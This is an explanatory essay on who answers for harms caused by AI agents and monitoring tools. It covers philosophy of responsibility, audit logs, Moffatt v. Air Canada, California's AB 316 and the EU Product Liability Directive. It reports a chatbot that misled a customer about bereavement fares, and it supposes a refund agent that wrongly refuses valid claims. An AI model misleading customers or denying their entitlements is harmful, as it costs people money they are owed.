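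### The argument against delegation

The case against making a monitoring tool accountable runs as follows:

1. To be accountable, an actor must be able to give reasons for its conduct, be judged on it and bear consequences.
2. A monitoring tool can do none of these.
3. A monitoring tool therefore cannot be accountable.
4. It can, however, give information to people who ask for reasons, judge and impose consequences.
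5. So it can inform accountability but cannot carry it.

The first premise restates Bovens's definition, so most of the dispute is about the second, which is too strong as it stands.

One question is whether an automated system can give reasons for its decisions. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, objects that a computer can consider only the kinds of data it can receive as inputs. This is true of a rule engine with no field for illness, which can't take account of a customer's stay in hospital. But an agent built on a language model can read her explanation, discuss it and propose an exception. If it refuses her request, the reasons it writes may not describe what caused the refusal, though people's explanations of their own decisions can have the same fault.

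It is harder for a tool to be judged. Anyone can measure a monitor's false alarms, but a forum also tells the actor that it should have behaved differently and expects a response. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends the minority view that some AI systems can deserve blame, in the limited sense that their behaviour can express attitudes of their own. Even if this is right, blaming the refund agent would not correct the wrong number in the rule file or get the customer her €80.

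A platform can automatically throttle an agent that has used up its error budget, and developers train models partly by penalising bad outputs. These penalties seem to meet the requirement of consequences if the only aim is to improve later behaviour, but people also want consequences to make an actor careful beforehand and to put things right for the victim. A manager who could lose a bonus may check the numbers twice, but the prospect of throttling won't make a rule engine do so. The harm from throttling also falls on the retailer and its waiting customers. An automatic service credit is a real penalty, but the provider that signed the contract pays it.

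*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* argues that an organisation's responsibility remains traceable to human beings. This is a reply to another objection, that a company, like software, has no mind but answers for itself through procedures such as a complaints desk and a standard letter, so software that follows the same procedures could be accountable too. An authority can summon the retailer's director, who can find out why the rule said 20 days, have it changed and pay the customer from the company's money. A governance platform has no director or money, and it can't overrule the managers who configured it.

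This reply doesn't rule out responsibility for other kinds of software. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a proposal by the philosopher Christian List to treat some AI systems much like organisations and give them a form of moral and legal responsibility. Such a system would need far more independence than a monitoring tool has. Organisations can also fail to account for themselves, however many people they employ, as when a retailer answers every complaint with "the system declined your claim".

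The argument therefore still holds, but in a narrower form. Current tools can draft explanations and carry out penalties, but someone else still owns the rule and the money and can change either.

### Which barriers do logs lower?

In 1996 Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and described four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper and colleagues re-examined these barriers for machine learning. Logs lower some of them, but a monitoring platform can also make each one worse.

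"Many hands" means that so many people contributed to a system that nobody can tell who caused the harm. One company trained the refund agent's model, another wrote its prompt, the retailer's engineer changed the rule, and a manager approved the release. Good records help most with this barrier, because an investigator can use the version history to trace the refused mixer refund to the engineer's edit within minutes.

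Tracing a fault across several companies is harder, since they may not want to share their logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company could publish a signed reference to its own record, along with a few non-sensitive details such as the model version. An auditor could then confirm that the records fit together without reading the confidential parts. But the platform itself involves more companies, including its vendor and the company behind the model judge. If a bad refund gets through, the retailer and the vendor may disagree about whether the vendor's gateway or the retailer's rule was at fault.

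Nissenbaum uses "bugs" to mean the habit of treating software errors as natural hazards that nobody has to answer for. A dated log can rule out this excuse if it records that staff knew about a fault for six weeks and left it alone. But performance targets can make the excuse available again. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. As long as it performs as promised, its developers can dismiss each missed tumour as an expected error. The retailer could dismiss its 300 violations a month in the same way, because they are well within its objective, but somebody chose that objective and should have to justify it.

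Blaming the computer discourages people from looking for human causes. A log helps if it links each refusal to the people who wrote and approved the rule. A log whose 100,000 daily entries name only "refund-agent" makes the problem worse, because a reader could easily conclude that the agent set the policy. People can also use the log to find a human scapegoat, such as the hurried supervisor in the moral crumple zone. Cooper and colleagues add that manufacturers sometimes blame users for misusing a product whose instructions were unclear or misleading, and cite accidents with Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

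Of the barriers to accountability, logs affect ownership without liability the least. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for the harm those products cause. Even a perfect log doesn't cancel the disclaimer, and it may strengthen the vendor's position if the vendor stores it and treats it as a trade secret. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for some harms, which would make the party best placed to prevent the harm pay for it, even if nobody has proved fault.

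### Matthias's responsibility gap

The four barriers make it hard to identify who is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that when machines learn, there may be no responsible person. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual how it will behave, so control passes from the manufacturer to the operator. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.

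A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting causes a considerable financial loss. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which would be unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

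A good average doesn't close the responsibility gap. Matthias argues in a footnote that saying 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility, because it doesn't guarantee against errors. The same is true of a dashboard that shows 99.99% compliance.

The mixer case contains no such gap, because the mistake has an obvious human source. A better example would be a refusal caused by the agent misreading an unusual Portuguese phrase that no test had included. Although nobody could have predicted that refusal, the retailer had measured its violations and could expect roughly 300 a month. That may not be enough to blame anyone for one particular refusal, but it does give the retailer a duty to look for the affected customers and pay them.

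Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap seem wider than it is. People can still have duties and legal liability when no one is to blame. Matthias also accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers, which comes close to saying that people can be held responsible for deciding to use it.

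Some philosophers deny that a responsibility gap exists. Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. Danaher summarises part of the reasoning as a dilemma. If the harm can be traced to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If it can't, and machines are not fit to be blamed, then nobody has escaped deserved blame, so there is still no gap.

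The second half of this dilemma holds for blame but not for payment. A customer who has lost €80 can reasonably ask the retailer to return it even if nobody deserves criticism. *Find the Gap* argues more usefully against Matthias that gaps in knowledge and control are routine among people too. A shop manager can't foresee everything a new assistant will tell customers, but we still think the manager has some responsibility for the shop. The article treats responsibility as a set of social practices, justified partly because holding people responsible helps them become more responsible. On that view, the retailer should name an owner for the refund agent before anything goes wrong, so that someone has a reason to learn how it fails.

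Danaher argues instead that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome, because some choices are tragic and leave whoever makes them with a moral burden. The argument might apply to deciding which of two patients gets the last hospital bed, but hardly to deciding whether a mixer came back on time.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions, tracking and tracing, for people to have enough control over an autonomous system to be responsible for it. They developed their account for weapons and extended it to self-driving cars. Neither condition requires a person to approve every action.

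Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Getting the right result in familiar cases isn't enough. They give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies very well, but researchers discovered that it was relying on snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. The refund agent might likewise seem to judge whether a customer has a good excuse while actually responding to how well she writes.

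Tracing requires at least one person who helps design or use the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Control can fail if this understanding is split between two people. For example, the provider's engineers may know that the refund agent often misreads Portuguese but think that refunds are the retailer's responsibility. The retailer's manager may accept that refunds are her responsibility but believe that the agent handles every language well.

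A platform could keep evidence for each part of the test.

| Condition | What the platform could record | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Decisions on pairs of invented claims that differ in one fact, and the reasons for successful appeals | Which facts ought to matter |
| Tracing: understanding | The known faults the provider reported, when the manager received them, and how well she predicted the agent's decisions in a test | Whether she would recognise a new kind of fault |
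| Tracing: ownership | Her signed acceptance, what it covers, her power to stop the agent, and who replaces her | Whether she had a real choice about accepting |

The paired claims are probably the most informative of these records. The retailer could submit the same claim with delivery dates 24 and 34 days ago, and the decision should change. It could also submit the claim in Dutch and in Portuguese, and the decision should stay the same. A single log entry can't provide this evidence because it shows only what the agent did, not what it would have done if the facts had been different.

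Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. If the manager deliberately configured the agent to refuse every tenth valid claim, the agent would track her reasons, the refusals would trace back to her, and the records would be strong evidence against her.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

A court or tribunal can decide who pays without settling these philosophical questions. The best-known case about an AI system's promises to a customer also concerned a refund. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother died. The chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which Air Canada did not allow.

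The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. Dentons' *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* recounts that an airline representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt still didn't get the partial refund.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission", as quoted in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

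The decision, dated 14 February 2024, rested on ordinary negligence. The airline had failed to take reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*. The award was about 650 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees, according to Business Law Today, which also points out that the tribunal is not a court. Its decision doesn't bind courts, and it concerned a wrong statement, not a payment by an agent. But the reasoning applies easily to the retailer. The airline had the duty, so it had to pay for the misunderstanding its chatbot caused. The tribunal didn't need to find out which employee, if any, deserved blame.

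### California's AB 316

California has written a similar answer into law. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The law rules out one defense but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The plaintiff still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether others share the fault. Part of Matthias's problem therefore remains in California, because a company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular failure. That argument will be hard to make if logs show that the agent had already made the same mistake.

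AB 316's future depends partly on the federal government. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes a March 2026 federal framework that recommends that Congress bar many AI-specific state rules but leave states their traditional powers over matters such as fraud and consumer protection. The framework doesn't itself override AB 316.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further, but for a narrower range of harms. Its new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Products that reached the market earlier remain under the 1985 directive.

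Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if nobody proves they were careless. For an AI system, the manufacturer is normally the company that developed it, but a business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can take on the same liability. The retailer might therefore count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies its refund agent.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the woman with the mixer can't use it to recover her €80. She would have to rely on her contract and consumer law. But if a defective AI assistant erased her family photographs, she could have a claim against its developer.

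She would normally have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the loss. That is difficult for someone who can't see the software or its logs, so Article 9 of the directive lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the logs contain millions of entries.

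Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove. The court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but will usually need good records to do so.

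Deleting logs early is risky. Claims can generally arise for ten years after a product reaches the market, but the AI Act only requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for six months. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company still has, so lawful deletion doesn't automatically lead to a presumption of defect. But a developer that deletes everything after six months may have no evidence to defend itself against a claim in year eight.

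### How a log can protect a company and incriminate it

Lowenstein Sandler, which advises companies on such evidence, says regulators and private claimants in the United States keep asking what a company claimed about its system, what the system did, and what the company knew when the risk appeared. A company can use a good log to answer these questions in its favour. Suppose a customer accuses the retailer of ignoring its agent's mistakes with Portuguese messages. If the records show that an alert arrived on Monday, an engineer confirmed the fault on Tuesday and the retailer repaid 40 customers by Friday, the retailer has a strong defence. Its defence would be much weaker if it had done all this without recording it.

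The same log could also show that the alert arrived in March and nobody opened it until May. This can easily happen to a company that monitors more than it can review. The retailer's monitor flags nine real violations a day, but staff who read only the 100 riskiest alerts find at most six of them. At least three a day, or about 90 a month, go unread. A lawyer who obtains the log could present each one as a warning the retailer ignored.

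The retailer could reasonably reply that those three violations were among 909 unread alerts, so only about 1 in 300 was real, and that having an alert in a database is not the same as knowing about a violation. This reply will be more convincing if the retailer recorded at the time how it ranked the alerts, why it hired no more reviewers and what it found when it sampled the rest. It will be less convincing if the retailer's website promised that trained staff checked every suspicious case.

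A log can also show full compliance with the wrong standard. Under EU consumer law, a seller generally has to put right faults that existed at delivery and appear within two years, usually by first repairing or replacing the product. The retailer's policy allows refunds for only 30 days. If the agent closes every later claim without offering a repair, the log will show perfect compliance with the policy while also listing customers whose legal rights the retailer may have ignored.

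Some managers may conclude that it is safer to record less, and this can defeat a claimant who has no other evidence, which is why the European rules on disclosure matter. But ignorance is a poor defence where liability depends on what a careful company should have known. US courts can also penalise a party that destroys relevant records when it expects a lawsuit. Insurance gives companies another reason to keep records. Lowenstein Sandler reports that standard general liability insurance forms introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and that cover for such risks increasingly depends on records of how a system worked and what controls it had.

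The retailer's lawyers should therefore help decide, before any dispute, what to log and how long to keep it. They can reasonably object to storing a customer's diagnosis or an engineer's idle speculation about who was at fault. They shouldn't be able to remove the approvals, the alerts or the dates on which staff read them, because a wrongly refused customer would need those entries.
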